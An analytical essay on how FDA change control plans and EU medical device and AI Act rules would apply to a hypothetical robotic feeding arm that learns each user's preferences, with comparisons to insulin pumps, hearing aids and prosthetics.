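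The FDA's summary of the iLet software mentions no PCCP. Presumably it did not need one, because reviewers assessed the adaptation as part of the device, and adjusting doses is what the device was cleared to do. In April 2026 the FDA cleared an iLet pump with a PCCP, according to Innolitics' *iLet ACE Pump*. But the pump only delivers the insulin, and the software that learns the doses is legally a separate device.

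### Adapting to a target and learning the target

The iLet's task can be reduced to a very simple rule. This one is an illustration and much cruder than Beta Bionics' own algorithms:

$$b \leftarrow b + k\,(G - G^{*})$$

Here *b* is the rate of background insulin, *G* is the wearer's average glucose overnight, *G\** is the target and *k* is the step size. If the target is 120, the average is 150 and *k* is 0.005, the software raises the rate by 0.15 units an hour. If that is too much and the next night's average is 100, the rule lowers the rate by 0.10. The next measurement will show whether the software made a mistake, provided the sensor works and the mistake was not dangerous. Doctors can then use the HbA1c test to check independently whether the adaptation has worked for that person.

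The invented arm also learns from an error, but its error is the gap between the choice the user made and the choice the model expected. If the user picks the fast approach at lunch because they misunderstood the question, the weights move towards speed just as they would after a considered answer. The arm has no sensor that measures how fast the user wants the fork to come. Later answers may correct the mistake, but only if the user notices it and can give a different answer.

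The hearing aid is the closest precedent for a robot that learns its objective, because its target is the wearer's own preference. But the wearer adjusts it directly, by turning a wheel and hearing the result, so the device does not have to infer anything. When a robot infers its objective from physical corrections, a caregiver who pushes the arm away from the user's eyes may unknowingly also change the weight the robot gives to clearance from the lips.

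| Device | What the adaptation aims at | How a mistake shows up | How the user can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bose Hearing Aid | The sound the wearer prefers | The wearer hears it, and an audiologist can compare the setting with a prescription | Turn the wheel back or take out the earbuds |
| iLet | A fixed glucose level | Sensor readings and blood tests | Treat the high or low glucose, or go back to another way of dosing |
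| Coapt Complete Control | The movement the wearer intends | The prosthesis makes a different movement | Recalibrate |
| Invented feeding arm | The approach the user prefers | Discomfort, an unfinished meal or an injury | Stop the arm, if they can, or give more feedback |

### What carries over to a robot that touches its user

The iLet shows that the FDA will allow software to adapt without supervision even when a mistake could be fatal. This precedent helps the maker of a feeding arm when the arm is learning to meet a measurable target. If a therapist decided that the fork should stop four centimetres from a particular user's lips, the arm could learn to allow for that person's tremor and stop at that distance more accurately. A trial could measure the distance directly. The precedent gives much less support to an arm that chooses the distance itself.

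The iLet's caps are also harder to copy than they seem. A limit on insulin relates fairly directly to the harm, even though people differ in how much they need. A force limit does not prevent choking, so the invented arm would need separate limits on timing and distance, and the right values would depend on the user.

Coapt's clearances are most relevant to how the user controls the arm. If the owner steered it with an eye tracker or a muscle sensor, recalibrating that input at home would closely resemble what Coapt's customers do. But the maker should not expect to need as little evidence for a learned objective, because errors in it can be harder to notice. When a prosthetic hand opens instead of closing, the wearer may drop a cup but sees the mistake at once, whereas a feeding arm that has gradually learned to hurry its user may still seem to be working normally.

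The hearing aid offers a good model for a clinical study. Therapists could set up a robotic arm for every participant. Half the participants would keep the therapist's settings for a month, and half would teach the arm themselves. Researchers could compare how much people ate, how often they coughed, and which approach they preferred when they did not know whose settings the arm was using. A therapist's judgement would be a rougher benchmark than NAL-NL2, but it would give researchers something to compare the learned settings with.

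The results would still not transfer easily from hearing-aid users to people who need a feeding arm. Bose advises people with poor dexterity, poor vision or significant dementia to see a hearing professional, and nearly everyone who needs a feeding arm has trouble using their hands. The FDA has therefore accepted self-fitting mainly for people who can work the controls and remove the device. Someone who cannot lift their arms may be unable to do either.

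## Could an FDA change control plan cover a learned reward function?

Bose and Beta Bionics made adaptation part of the device that FDA reviewers assessed, so neither company had to ask permission each time a user's settings changed. The maker of the hypothetical feeding arm could try the same approach. Alternatively, it could treat each new set of weights as a change to the device and ask the FDA to authorise such changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The choice depends on whether an arm that has learned new weights is still the device the FDA authorised, and the agency's guidance does not directly answer that.

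### Is an update a change to the device?

The FDA's vocabulary suggests that a change control plan could cover a learned reward function. The guidance covers continuous learning and has a category for changes that suit one patient. When the moderator of a January 2025 webinar asked whether the guidance applied to continuously learning or adaptive devices, the FDA's Nicholas Petrick replied that in general it did. Regulators elsewhere use the same categories. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (August 2026) lists adaptation to individual patients among the changes a plan may describe.

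If this reading is right, every update has to pass the ordinary test for changes. One answer at lunch switched the hypothetical arm from the slow approach to the fast one, and a faster fork near the user's face could significantly affect safety. Without a change control plan, the maker would have to make a new submission to the FDA before the arm was used at the next meal. If the updated arm also counted as a new version, its label would need a new unique device identifier.

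But the guidance can support the opposite reading. The FDA wrote it for software that "the manufacturer intends to modify over time", and it defines training data as data the manufacturer uses to build a model. When a user picks the fast approach at lunch, the manufacturer is not modifying anything and may never hear about it. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, an ultrasound aid automatically adjusts the scanner's settings during an examination. The plan covers retraining the model that spots abnormalities, but the FDA does not treat the adjustments as modifications.

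On this second reading, reviewers would assess the learning rule once, together with its features, its limits and all the weights it could reach. The maker would need no plan for the weights, but it would have to show before sale that every setting the arm might learn was acceptable. Altering the step size or adding a feature later would still count as a change.

Whether learning has changed a device is better judged by whether the evidence gathered before sale covered the result than by who or what altered a stored number. A caregiver who teaches Obi a new spoon position alters a stored number, and nobody thinks this makes Obi a new device. By this test, an arm with two weights and hard limits on both is operating normally when one weight moves from 0.40 to 0.46. An arm that retrains a neural network in the user's kitchen has changed, because nobody could have tested all the networks it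 might end up with.

The maker should settle with the FDA which reading applies before it files, because it can't rely on both. A plan is only for changes that would otherwise need a new submission, so a company that proposes one for updates to its weights concedes that each update could be significant.

According to FDA slides on section 515C, a plan is available if the device "remains safe and effective without any change". But the factory setting of four centimetres from the lips suited neither user in the earlier example, so for them the arm is not safe and effective until it has learned something. The maker could have a therapist choose each user's starting weights, or exclude such users. Otherwise it would have to argue, as in the second reading, that learning is part of the device's normal function.

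A class I arm that is exempt from submission cannot have a change control plan, so its maker would only need to check whether learning had taken the arm beyond the limits of the exemption. If it had not, the arm could keep learning with the least formality even though no reviewer had examined it, which is hard to justify on safety grounds.

### A draft plan for the invented arm

Suppose instead that the FDA has agreed to consider the arm for class II through a De Novo request, and regards weight updates as changes. The FDA expects to write special controls for any AI device it authorises with a plan by this route, and these may include requirements for the plan itself. The first maker's plan could therefore influence what the FDA requires of later ones. Proposing a plan is not especially risky, because if reviewers cannot accept it, the maker can withdraw the plan and the FDA may still authorise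 the arm, which would then go on sale with its learning switched off.

The maker might draft the plan as follows. All the figures are invented.

| Field | Draft for the invented arm | Fit with the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted changes | The weights on speed and clearance may change for each user. The features, step size, planner and safety functions may not | Good |
| Bounds | Speed stays between 0.30 and 0.50, and clearance between 0.50 and 0.70. Neither moves by more than 0.02 per meal | Good |
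| Trigger | The user's own choices during a meal. A caregiver's push counts only if the user confirms it | Fair |
| Acceptance criteria | In 500 simulated approaches, the fork always stops at least 2 cm from the lips and stays under a set speed near the face. The new weights also predict answers held back from training at least as well as the old ones | Good for the limits, poor for the predictions |
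| Rollback | One command restores the previous weights or the factory weights. Two emergency stops in a meal restore the factory weights automatically | Good |
| Notice to the user | Before the next meal, the screen and speaker describe the change in plain words. It takes effect only if the user accepts | Good |

The first two rows fit the guidance well. When the FDA asks which parts of the software may change during retraining, its examples include "only a certain set of coefficients", which describes the arm's weights exactly. They also include loss functions, the formulas that score a model's errors during training. A loss function is different from the arm's reward function, but its inclusion means the FDA does not expect every mathematical objective in a device to stay fixed.

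The FDA's only statement on bounds is that guardrails may be helpful for automatic updates. IMDRF says manufacturers should clearly establish boundaries for the changes they propose, but its document is not binding, and IMDRF deliberately left open which types of change are acceptable.

Bounds also make testing practical. If the maker tested each weight in steps of 0.01, the draft would allow 21 values of each, or 441 combinations, and engineers could run all of them on a real arm with a dummy head. The FDA says that more comprehensive testing can potentially support a broader set of modifications, so a reviewer might accept the whole range. This method does not scale to eight features, which at the same spacing would give about 38 billion combinations. The maker would then need to test a sample or provide a mathematical proof covering the whole range.

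The limit of 0.02 per meal protects against a careless answer. In the earlier example, one choice moved the weight on speed by 0.062. Under the draft, a user would have to choose the fast approach at three meals in a row before the arm switched. The drawback is that a user who meant the first choice would have two more slow meals.

### Automatic or manual?

The draft makes the user accept each change, partly because of how regulators define an automatic change. The FDA counts a change as manual if any step requires human input. IMDRF lists the people whose input it means, including the user and the patient.

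A literal reading of this is unconvincing. It would make all learning from feedback manual, since the arm changes its weights only after a person has done something. The manufacturer would like that result, because the FDA's extra caution applies to automatic changes. But a user who picks between two approaches at lunch is choosing how to receive the next bite, and has probably never heard of the weights. The software calculates how much to change them and makes the change.

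If the screen shows that the fork will come faster from now on, and the user accepts, a person has reviewed and decided on the change itself. This would greatly strengthen the claim that the change is manual, or at least partly manual and partly automatic. It also answers the FDA's question of whether users can opt out of an update. The drawback is one more prompt at mealtimes for people who may already find answering tiring, and a user who accepts every prompt just to continue eating is not reviewing the changes carefully.

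Rollback is easier to include in a change control plan, because the FDA already asks manufacturers whether they have criteria for returning a device to an earlier version. But earlier weights are not necessarily safer. If a user's neck has weakened since March, a feeding robot restored to its March weights may bring the fork too close, so old weights should pass the same checks as new ones.

### One user cannot supply independent test data

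The draft fits less well as a way to show that the new weights are right for the user. The FDA wants test data to be independent of the training data, and generally to come from different sites. The maker should also keep its developers away from the test data, so that they cannot tune the software to pass. An arm that learns from one person has only one site, and every answer comes from that person at the same table.

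Holding back some of the user's answers for testing does not help much. Participants with paralysis in the Stretch study managed about 41 comparisons in half an hour. If the arm reserved a fifth of these, it would have eight. Weights that predicted no better than a coin toss would still get at least six of the eight right about one time in seven. And if the user had misunderstood the question throughout, the reserved answers would reflect the same misunderstanding.

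The best reply is that the maker should test the learning procedure instead of each person's weights. It could recruit 60 people whose data the developers had never seen, have each person teach a robotic arm for a month, and measure how they fared. Each person would count as one independent test case. The FDA accepted much the same reasoning for the Bose Hearing Aid.

This is probably the right way to read "independent" for a personal device, if reviewers will allow it, but it leaves a gap in the evidence. Even if none of the 60 came to harm, the true rate of harm could be as high as about 5%. A trial of typical users would also provide little evidence about the risk to someone who moves in an unusual way, so the fixed limits on distance and speed have to protect that person.

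At the webinar, a member of an ethics review board asked whether tests on people under an authorised plan would need the FDA's permission for a clinical investigation. Aneesh Deoras of the FDA said it would depend on the device. He thought most such tests would probably not pose significant risk, and that a change serious enough to need permission would probably not be eligible for a plan. The arm's maker should therefore not plan to try out unfamiliar approaches near a user's face just to collect test answers.

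### The user's preference is the reference standard

Engineers test software by comparing its output with a reference standard, which the FDA describes as the most suitable way to define the true condition in each case. For the arm's mouth tracker, the standard could be a careful measurement of where the mouth is. The learned weights should match what the user wants, but the main evidence of what the user wants is the same feedback that produced the weights.

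The FDA recognizes that the standard used to test a device may contain errors, and it asks whether those errors are independent of the device's errors or tend to occur with them. Here they would occur together because the user's selections both train the arm and serve as the standard. If a user with a tremor keeps selecting the wrong picture, the arm learns the wrong preference and then scores well against a record of those selections.

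The maker can reply by separating safety from preference. A plan could set pass marks for things that can be measured without asking what the user prefers, such as how close the fork came, how often the user coughed and how much food was left on the plate. To check preference, the maker could use a different method from the one that trained the arm, such as a blind comparison a week later or an interview with a therapist. Neither would be perfect, but their errors would be less likely to match the arm's.

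The FDA also treats patients' preferences as evidence. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, a list from the FDA's device centre, includes plans to finalise guidance on using patient preference information throughout a product's life. This information usually describes how a group of patients would trade benefits against risks. It could help justify letting users choose a faster approach, but it could not show that the arm had correctly learned what a particular user wanted.

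The maker has to keep to whatever standard it picks. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but has to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, so it needs a new submission. The arm's maker could have the same problem if its plan relied on interviews and a user then lost the ability to speak. It would be natural to ask the caregiver instead, but that would be a different standard, so a careful plan would name the substitute in advance.

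The maker could also claim only that the arm adjusts within tested limits in response to feedback, not that it learns what the user wants. Reviewers could check this narrower claim fairly thoroughly.

### Three new versions a day

A change control plan requires the maker to test each version before releasing it. A robot arm that updates after every meal, three times a day, would produce 1,095 versions a year, and a thousand arms would produce more than a million. Each version would have its own record, and no quality department could review them one at a time.

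Software could do most of this testing. Under the draft, the robot saves feedback until the meal is over, which leaves hours to run the 500 simulated approaches and reject any weights that fail. The FDA already contemplates automatic updates while a device is not in use. A simulation cannot show how a worn joint behaves, so before sale the maker would have to test the physical arm across the permitted range with both new and worn parts.

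Comparing the updated device with the original is especially useful here because five small updates based on one-sided feedback would move the weights to the corner of the permitted range, where speed and clearance count equally.

This reply works, but it undermines the case for having a plan. If engineers have tested the whole range before sale, and the arm blocks anything outside it, then nobody makes a new judgement when the arm updates after sale. The updates are then very close to being part of the device's normal operation. A maker with evidence this good should probably ask the FDA to assess the learning as a function of the device, and keep the plan for changes its engineers will make later, such as a better mouth tracker or a wider range of weights.

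### Features that nobody listed

A plan has to list specific changes in advance. A system like FLEX cannot meet this condition because it turns users' remarks into new features. If a user says "mind my glasses" and a language model writes code to measure the distance from the glasses, the maker cannot have tested that code beforehand.

An exchange at the webinar supports the same conclusion. A participant asked whether a plan could add AI methods to a device that had none. MiRa Jacobs of the FDA said it would depend on the device and the scope of the changes. Petrick added that it could be problematic, because the studies behind the original software might be very different from those that AI requires. A plan for unspecified features would be even weaker, since there would be no studies to cite.

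The maker could instead ship a library of tested features with their weights set to zero. The library might include distance from the eyes, glasses, hearing aids and breathing tubes, as well as the length of the pause between bites. The robot would then use the user's words to select a feature, and switching it on would be a weight change like any other. Twenty optional features have over a million possible combinations, but limiting the arm to three at once would reduce that to 1,351, before counting the different weights. That is still a lot to test, though a company could do most of it in simulation.

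A new feature that makes the arm more cautious towards one thing can make it less cautious towards another. When the caregiver in the earlier example pushed the fork away from the user's eyes, it moved closer to the lips. Any request that the library does not cover should therefore go to the manufacturer, which could build the feature and file for it, even if the feature is meant only to add caution. The user might wait months, which is a real loss for someone with an unusual need, and a change control plan offers no obvious way to avoid the wait.

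### Could feedback change the intended use?

A plan cannot take a device outside the intended use that its manufacturer declared, but nobody declares anything when a weight changes.

One of the FDA's hypothetical cases is similar. A company retrains software that detects when a hospital patient becomes unstable, and finds that the new version can also predict instability, which nobody had planned. The company needs a new submission because it wants to add prediction to the device's indications and its plan has no method for testing predictions. The FDA does not say what would happen if the company made no claim about the new ability.

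Suppose a user of the hypothetical arm gradually develops a serious swallowing disorder, which the maker's labelling excludes. The user keeps choosing slower approaches and longer pauses, and after two months the arm feeds them much as a device for people with swallowing disorders would. Because the labelling has not changed and the maker may not know what has happened, the intended use has probably not changed either. But nobody has tested the arm for people with this disorder, and its adaptation may have hidden the problem by making meals seem manageable.

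The maker's position would be weaker if it collected data from its robot arms, saw this pattern in hundreds of homes and adjusted the factory weights to suit it. The company would have decided to make that change, which would start to look like an intention to serve those users.

The maker has the most control over the arm's purpose when it chooses the features. An arm that scores only speed and clearance cannot learn to pursue a very different purpose. If the maker added a feature that rewarded the user for leaning forward, some users and therapists would teach the arm to stop farther away so that the user exercises their neck, and the feeding aid would in effect become a rehabilitation device. The maker should check each feature for the purposes it might serve, and the arm could prompt a professional review when the weights stay at a limit for several weeks.

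### Whose objectives are "human-defined"?

The FDA defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The arm works out its objective from feedback, so one could argue that no human has defined that objective. In that case, the arm would not be AI under the definition, and the FDA's guidance on AI devices would not apply to it.

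Users define an objective, in the ordinary sense, when they know what their feedback will change, as when they set a slider to "faster" or accept a change after reading what it does. The caregiver who pushed the fork away from the user's eyes, and so taught the arm to come in faster, did not define the new objective, because they caused it unknowingly and would have objected if anyone had described it.

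The most sensible answer is that the arm has objectives at two levels. Its engineers gave it the fixed task of finding weights that fit the user's feedback and then choosing the movement that scores highest. The arm stays within the definition because humans defined that task, and the learned weights are results of carrying it out. This answer also agrees with Petrick's statement that the guidance covers adaptive AI, which would make little sense if learning took a device out of scope.

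The phrase should not matter much in any case. FDA staff said at the webinar that they added the definition to align with an executive order on AI, so they did not draft it with learned objectives in mind. The definition sets the scope of a non-binding document and does not require a person to approve each objective. A maker also could not avoid section 515C by arguing that its arm was not AI, because the section applies to all kinds of devices.

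A change control plan gives little support to a manufacturer that might argue, after an accident, that the user defined the robot's objective and was responsible for the result. The manufacturer proposes the permitted changes, chooses the limits and answers to the FDA if the device departs from them, regardless of who gave the feedback.

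## How do EU medical device law and the AI Act treat such changes?

In the EU, outside review of a change to the hypothetical feeding arm depends first on the arm's class. As an eating aid, it would probably be in class I, so its maker alone would assess the arm and any later changes. Suppose the maker also sells a therapy version that learns from feedback in the same way but guides the user's hand along with the fork to exercise a weak arm. Because this version treats people by supplying energy to the body, it would normally be in class IIa or higher, and a notified body would have to assess it.

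### Changes that need a notified body's approval

Under the procedure in Annex IX of the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), the notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system and examines technical documentation. Section 4.10, as quoted in the online forum thread *Process of notifying changes to the notified body after internal audit*, requires approval for changes that "could affect the safety and performance of the device" or the conditions prescribed for its use. The FDA's rule for 510(k) devices covers changes that could *significantly* affect safety or effectiveness. The European text omits "significantly", which brings it closer to the FDA's stricter rule for devices with premarket approval.

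Section 4.10 applies to devices with their own certificate for technical documentation, mainly class III devices and certain implants. For other class IIa and IIb devices, notified bodies check the documentation of a sample, according to the *MDR Certification Process Consensus Document* (2026) from Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies. The therapy arm's maker would therefore look mainly to section 2.4. A manufacturer must report any planned substantial changes to its quality system or to the range of devices that system covers, as explained in *CE Product Substantial Change* (2022), a form from the Irish notified body NSAI. Team-NB also expects manufacturers to report planned substantial changes to the devices themselves, and the contract with the notified body usually states when.

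Both sections concern changes that the manufacturer plans. When a user picks the fast approach at lunch, the manufacturer has planned the learning rule but not this result, so the text leaves the same doubt as the FDA's guidance.

According to the Danish Medicines Agency's *FAQ on AI in medical devices*, if a device keeps learning in use, a notified body must approve the modifications after every software update that changes safety and performance. An arm that updated after each of three meals a day could need 1,095 approvals a year. At the €500 fee listed on NSAI's form, these would cost the maker nearly €550,000 a year for one arm. That would be commercially unworkable, so the maker has to persuade the notified body to accept the learning itself in advance.

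### Guidance that covers only older devices

The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on significant changes regarding the transitional provision under Article 120* (2023), known as MDCG 2020-3, applies only to "legacy devices", which companies may still sell under the directives that preceded the MDR. That permission ends on 31 December 2027 or 2028, depending on the device, or earlier if the company makes a significant change to the design or intended purpose. The group, which consists of representatives of the EU countries, states that the guidance does not explain how notified bodies assess changes to an approved design. Its guidance is not binding.

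A new learning arm cannot be a legacy device, but the guidance would matter to a company that wanted to add preference learning to an older exoskeleton. A design change counts as non-significant only if, among other things, it does not alter the device's built-in control mechanism or operating principle. Software that changes the exoskeleton's objective would probably fail that condition, so the company would need a certificate under the MDR.

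In one of the guidance's examples, a company has certified a short stent and a long one, and adding a length in between is not a significant change. The maker of the arm might argue by analogy that a learned weight between two tested weights should be treated the same way.

The argument is weaker for weights than for stents, because a stent of intermediate length behaves much like its neighbours, while an arm with intermediate weights may choose a different path. In the earlier example, the slow path scores 0.2 for speed and 0.8 for clearance, the fast path scores 0.8 and 0.3, and the better planner's path scores 0.5 and 0.7. The arm picks the slow path with weights of 0.2 on speed and 0.8 on clearance, and the fast path with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Testing only those two settings would miss the third path, which wins at 0.4 and 0.6, so the maker would have to test the inside of the range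 as well as its ends.

### When notified bodies will certify a device that learns

Conformity assessment has traditionally relied on getting the same result under the same conditions, as the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* points out, so notified bodies have been wary of devices that learn.

*Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices*, adopted in November 2024, is a questionnaire by Team-NB and IG-NB, the alliance of German notified bodies. It helps manufacturers prepare their applications, and notes that they have found it difficult to prove conformity for devices that update their models by learning in the field. Notified bodies do not currently consider such devices "certifiable" unless the manufacturer takes measures to keep them operating safely "within the scope of the validation" in the technical documentation.

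The second half of this sentence makes an exception, which people leave out when they summarise it as a ban on continuous learning. The exception fits the bounded version of the invented arm fairly well. In the draft written for the FDA, both weights stayed within a range small enough for engineers to test in full. If the software blocks everything outside that range, the arm stays within the scope of its validation however much it learns. An arm that wrote code for new features in response to a user's remarks would immediately fall outside that scope.

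Some of the questions would be hard to answer even for the bounded arm. Team-NB and IG-NB ask whether the manufacturer has compared AI with alternative methods, and whether the clinical benefit outweighs any additional risk compared with a conventional method for the same use. For a feeding arm, the conventional method is for an installer or therapist to enter the settings by hand, as Kinova's installers do for Jaco. The maker would need evidence that an arm that learns feeds people better than one carefully set up by hand. The experiments on learning from pushes and choices do not provide this, because they mostly compared a learning robot with one that had the wrong objective or used a different learning method.

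The questionnaire also asks whether the manufacturer has defined operating limits, such as dose limits, and how it ensures that the device stays within them. Dose limits suit an insulin pump better than a feeding robot, but the robot's maker could answer with limits on speed, distance and the pause between bites.

The questionnaire has no legal force, and notified bodies decide case by case. It also leaves out the AI Act, which the two associations planned to cover in a later revision.

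### The proposed European change control plan

Before the AI Act became law, *Market access of continuous learning AI systems in medicine*, a paper from the German engineering association VDE, proposed an "anticipatory" conformity assessment to avoid repeated approvals. The notified body would approve intended changes before the device went into service.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules*, published on 16 December 2025, would add a similar idea to the MDR. A manufacturer and its notified body could agree on a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), and the manufacturer could then make the planned changes without asking for approval each time. The European Parliament's public health committee has approved revisions that largely keep the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The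 full Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, must still adopt the same text. Until they do, manufacturers must follow the current Annex IX.

The European plan would have a similar purpose to the FDA's. But the manufacturer would agree it with a notified body that it had chosen and was paying, whereas in the United States one agency reviews every plan under one statute. Two notified bodies might accept different limits for the same learning rule, at least until they had shared guidance.

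That guidance will probably be based on the International Medical Device Regulators Forum's (IMDRF) guidance on such plans, according to *MDCG 2025-6* (June 2025), the Medical Device Coordination Group's set of answers on how the MDR and the AI Act fit together. The IMDRF published its principles in August 2026. They allow for adaptation to individual patients, so a maker could reasonably follow those principles in its designs now.

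A European plan would also share one gap with the American one. The maker would have to agree the plan with a notified body, but no notified body assesses the class I eating aid. Its maker therefore could not have a plan, and nobody would examine its learning rule before sale.

### When does learning become a "substantial modification"?

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and its most demanding product rules apply to "high-risk" systems. It defines an AI system as one that works towards "explicit or implicit objectives" and may adapt after deployment. The FDA's definition refers to human-defined objectives, so it is unclear whether a learned reward function fits. The EU definition avoids this problem because it includes implicit objectives and does not require a person to have defined them.

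AI in a medical device is high-risk under the AI Act if a notified body must assess the device and the AI is either a safety component or the device itself. The Medical Device Coordination Group therefore treats AI in class IIa, IIb and III devices as high-risk, but not AI in ordinary class I devices. The AI in the therapy arm would probably be high-risk and the AI in the eating aid would not.

Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the same customer keeps using it. Article 3(23) defines this as a change after sale that the provider (here, the manufacturer) did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter its intended purpose.

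Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn is not a substantial modification if the manufacturer determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation for the first assessment. The documentation must also explain the technical means that keep the system compliant.

The AI Act is a better starting point for a learning robot than the FDA's guidance, in which the agency commits only to considering plans with automatic changes. However, the Act requires the changes to be "pre-determined", and the maker cannot know in March that the weight a particular user places on speed will be 0.46 in June. On a strict reading, the maker has predetermined only that the robot may change.

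Under that reading, the exemption would apply to almost nothing, because no manufacturer knows exactly what a learning system will learn. It makes more sense to ask whether the manufacturer specified the learning rule, the range of results and the checks on each result. The Medical Device Coordination Group seems to take a similar view. It wants the changes to be clearly specified but "adaptable to the device's evolving nature", and it wants the manufacturer to describe the initial performance and how it will validate and manage later changes.

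On that view, the rules would sort changes to the invented therapy arm roughly as follows.

| Change | Likely result under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| A weight moves within the tested range described in the file | Predetermined, so no new assessment |
| The maker retrains the mouth tracker, following a protocol in the file | Predetermined, if the new version passes the planned tests |
| A user's remark leads the arm to write code for an untested feature | Not predetermined, and probably substantial |
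| An unplanned update measures clearance from the nose instead of the lips | Not predetermined, and substantial if it affects compliance, as it could for users with learned weights |
| The maker extends the arm to people with a serious swallowing disorder | New intended purpose, so a new assessment unless the first one covered it |

The group adds that a predetermined change should not count as a change to the certified device under section 4.10 of Annex IX either. Otherwise, a change exempted under the AI Act could still count as one under the MDR. But the MDR contains no such exemption, and the group's answers are guidance, which cannot amend the law. A notified body could accept the group's view today, but the December 2025 proposal would give it a firmer basis for doing so.

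The Act's definitions of data fit learning after sale less well. Under the Act, training data is any data a developer or a device uses to fit the system's adjustable parameters, so it includes a user's choice at lunch. The FDA limits the term to data the manufacturer uses. The Act defines testing data as data used to confirm the system's performance before it goes on the market. A user's weights don't exist yet at that stage, so the maker can test the learning rule and the range of allowed weights, but not the result for that user.

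### Feedback loops

A learning system that qualifies for the exemption for predetermined changes must still meet the Act's other requirements. Article 15(4) requires developers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs distort the inputs the system later learns from. Developers must also mitigate any loops that remain.

A feeding arm can easily create such a loop. Suppose the invented arm counts every meal without a correction as a choice of the approach it used. After the user's single choice at lunch, the fast approach was ahead by 0.003, with weights of about 0.46 on speed and 0.55 on clearance. The user then eats five meals with the fast approach without correcting the arm, perhaps because they are tired or cannot easily reach the switch. With the usual step size of 0.2, the weights become 0.74 on speed and 0.31 on clearance. The user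 would have to choose the slow approach five times in a row to reverse this, even though they chose the fast one only once.

The Act's rules on data cover biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, especially where outputs influence later inputs. Here the arm's speed influenced only the user's silence, but an arm that systematically treats weakness as approval would be biased in this sense against the people who find it hardest to correct. One could object that a fast approach is not a "biased" output, because the word often refers to discrimination, but the maker would be unwise to rely on that narrower meaning.

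Some remedies would be easy to implement. The arm could learn only from deliberate choices, or occasionally offer the slower approach again so that the user can compare. The weight limits in the FDA draft would also have stopped the drift with both weights at 0.50, although the arm would still have learned something the user never said. High-risk systems must log events automatically, and the maker could record in the log whether each update came from a choice or from the user's silence.

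### What the July 2026 regulation changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It replaced Article 43(3), on assessment procedures, and left Article 43(4) unchanged. The law firm Osborne Clarke has published a version of the Act with the changes marked, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

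Medical devices remain directly subject to the AI Act's high-risk rules, while machinery is now handled separately. The rules will apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where manufacturers can skip requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 because product law already protects people equally well. The feedback-loop rule falls within those articles, so in principle the Commission could limit it. It would first have to find equivalent protection in the MDR, which has no rule specifically on feedback loops.

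The December 2025 proposal could change more. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced* explains that it would amend the list that determines how the AI Act applies to each product law, to make the MDR the main regime for medical AI. If medical devices were moved to the separate track with machinery, most of the Act, including Article 43(4), would no longer apply to them directly. Manufacturers would lose the exemption for predetermined changes unless one were added to the MDR, so the proposed PCCP would become much more important.

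A transitional rule gives manufacturers a reason to start selling high-risk systems before the requirements apply. If a company lawfully sells at least one unit before then, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. The Medical Device Coordination Group had read the earlier text as applying to each unit separately, so its answer on this point is out of date. The maker of the therapy arm could sell a first unit in July 2028 and go on selling that model for years, but it would have to argue that thousands of arms with different learned weights still share one unchanged design. That argument is reasonable if the design consists of the learning rule and its limits, but it would be hard to sustain for software that creates its own features.

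Under the amended AI Act, notified bodies apply for designation by type of technology, and one of the codes covers AI systems that "learn from their environment". The code does not ensure that assessors understand such systems, but it shows that lawmakers expect notified bodies to assess them.

### Is a learned preference a safety component?

The same regulation narrowed the term "safety component", which helps decide whether AI is high-risk. A component qualifies if it has a safety function, which now means that its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property. It also qualifies if its failure or malfunction may endanger people or property, whatever its purpose.

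A new Article 6(1a) excludes AI used "solely" for purposes unrelated to safety, such as convenience, quality control or helping the user. Under Article 6(1b), however, AI still qualifies if its failure or malfunctioning "would endanger health and safety".

A manufacturer would naturally describe preference learning as assistance or convenience, since the arm learns how the user likes to eat. That description settles only the first test, whether a component has a safety function. The arm's force limit and emergency stop have one, and its reward function does not. Under the second test, the manufacturer has to ask what happens when the learning goes wrong.

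The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) use household heating to illustrate when software is a safety component. A thermostat that learns a family's routines is not a safety component if a mistake means only a cold room or a higher bill. Software that tunes a gas appliance for efficiency is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide. The draft lists "user preference optimisation" among functions that are not safety functions, but only where failure would not directly lead to risks to health or safety. The law firm Paul, Weiss likewise concludes from the draft that labelling software a "performance optimiser" does not stop it from being a safety component if a realistic failure creates a physical hazard.

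By this reasoning, the order in which the arm offers soup and bread is usually a matter of convenience. Approach speed, stopping distance and the pause between bites affect safety, because a wrong value could injure the user or make them choke. Software that learns both kinds of preference is not used "solely" for convenience, so the maker cannot exempt it on the basis of serving order alone.

The maker's best counterargument is that nothing failed or malfunctioned when the caregiver's pushes taught the arm to come in faster. The European Commission takes a broader view of failure in the draft, which counts incorrect outputs, drift and timing errors as possible failures, and external influences as possible causes. A learned speed that is wrong for the user fits that description fairly well. However, the draft lists failure modes and effects among the key evidence for this test, and an ordinary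 fault analysis is likely to miss an objective that the arm learned correctly from misleading feedback.

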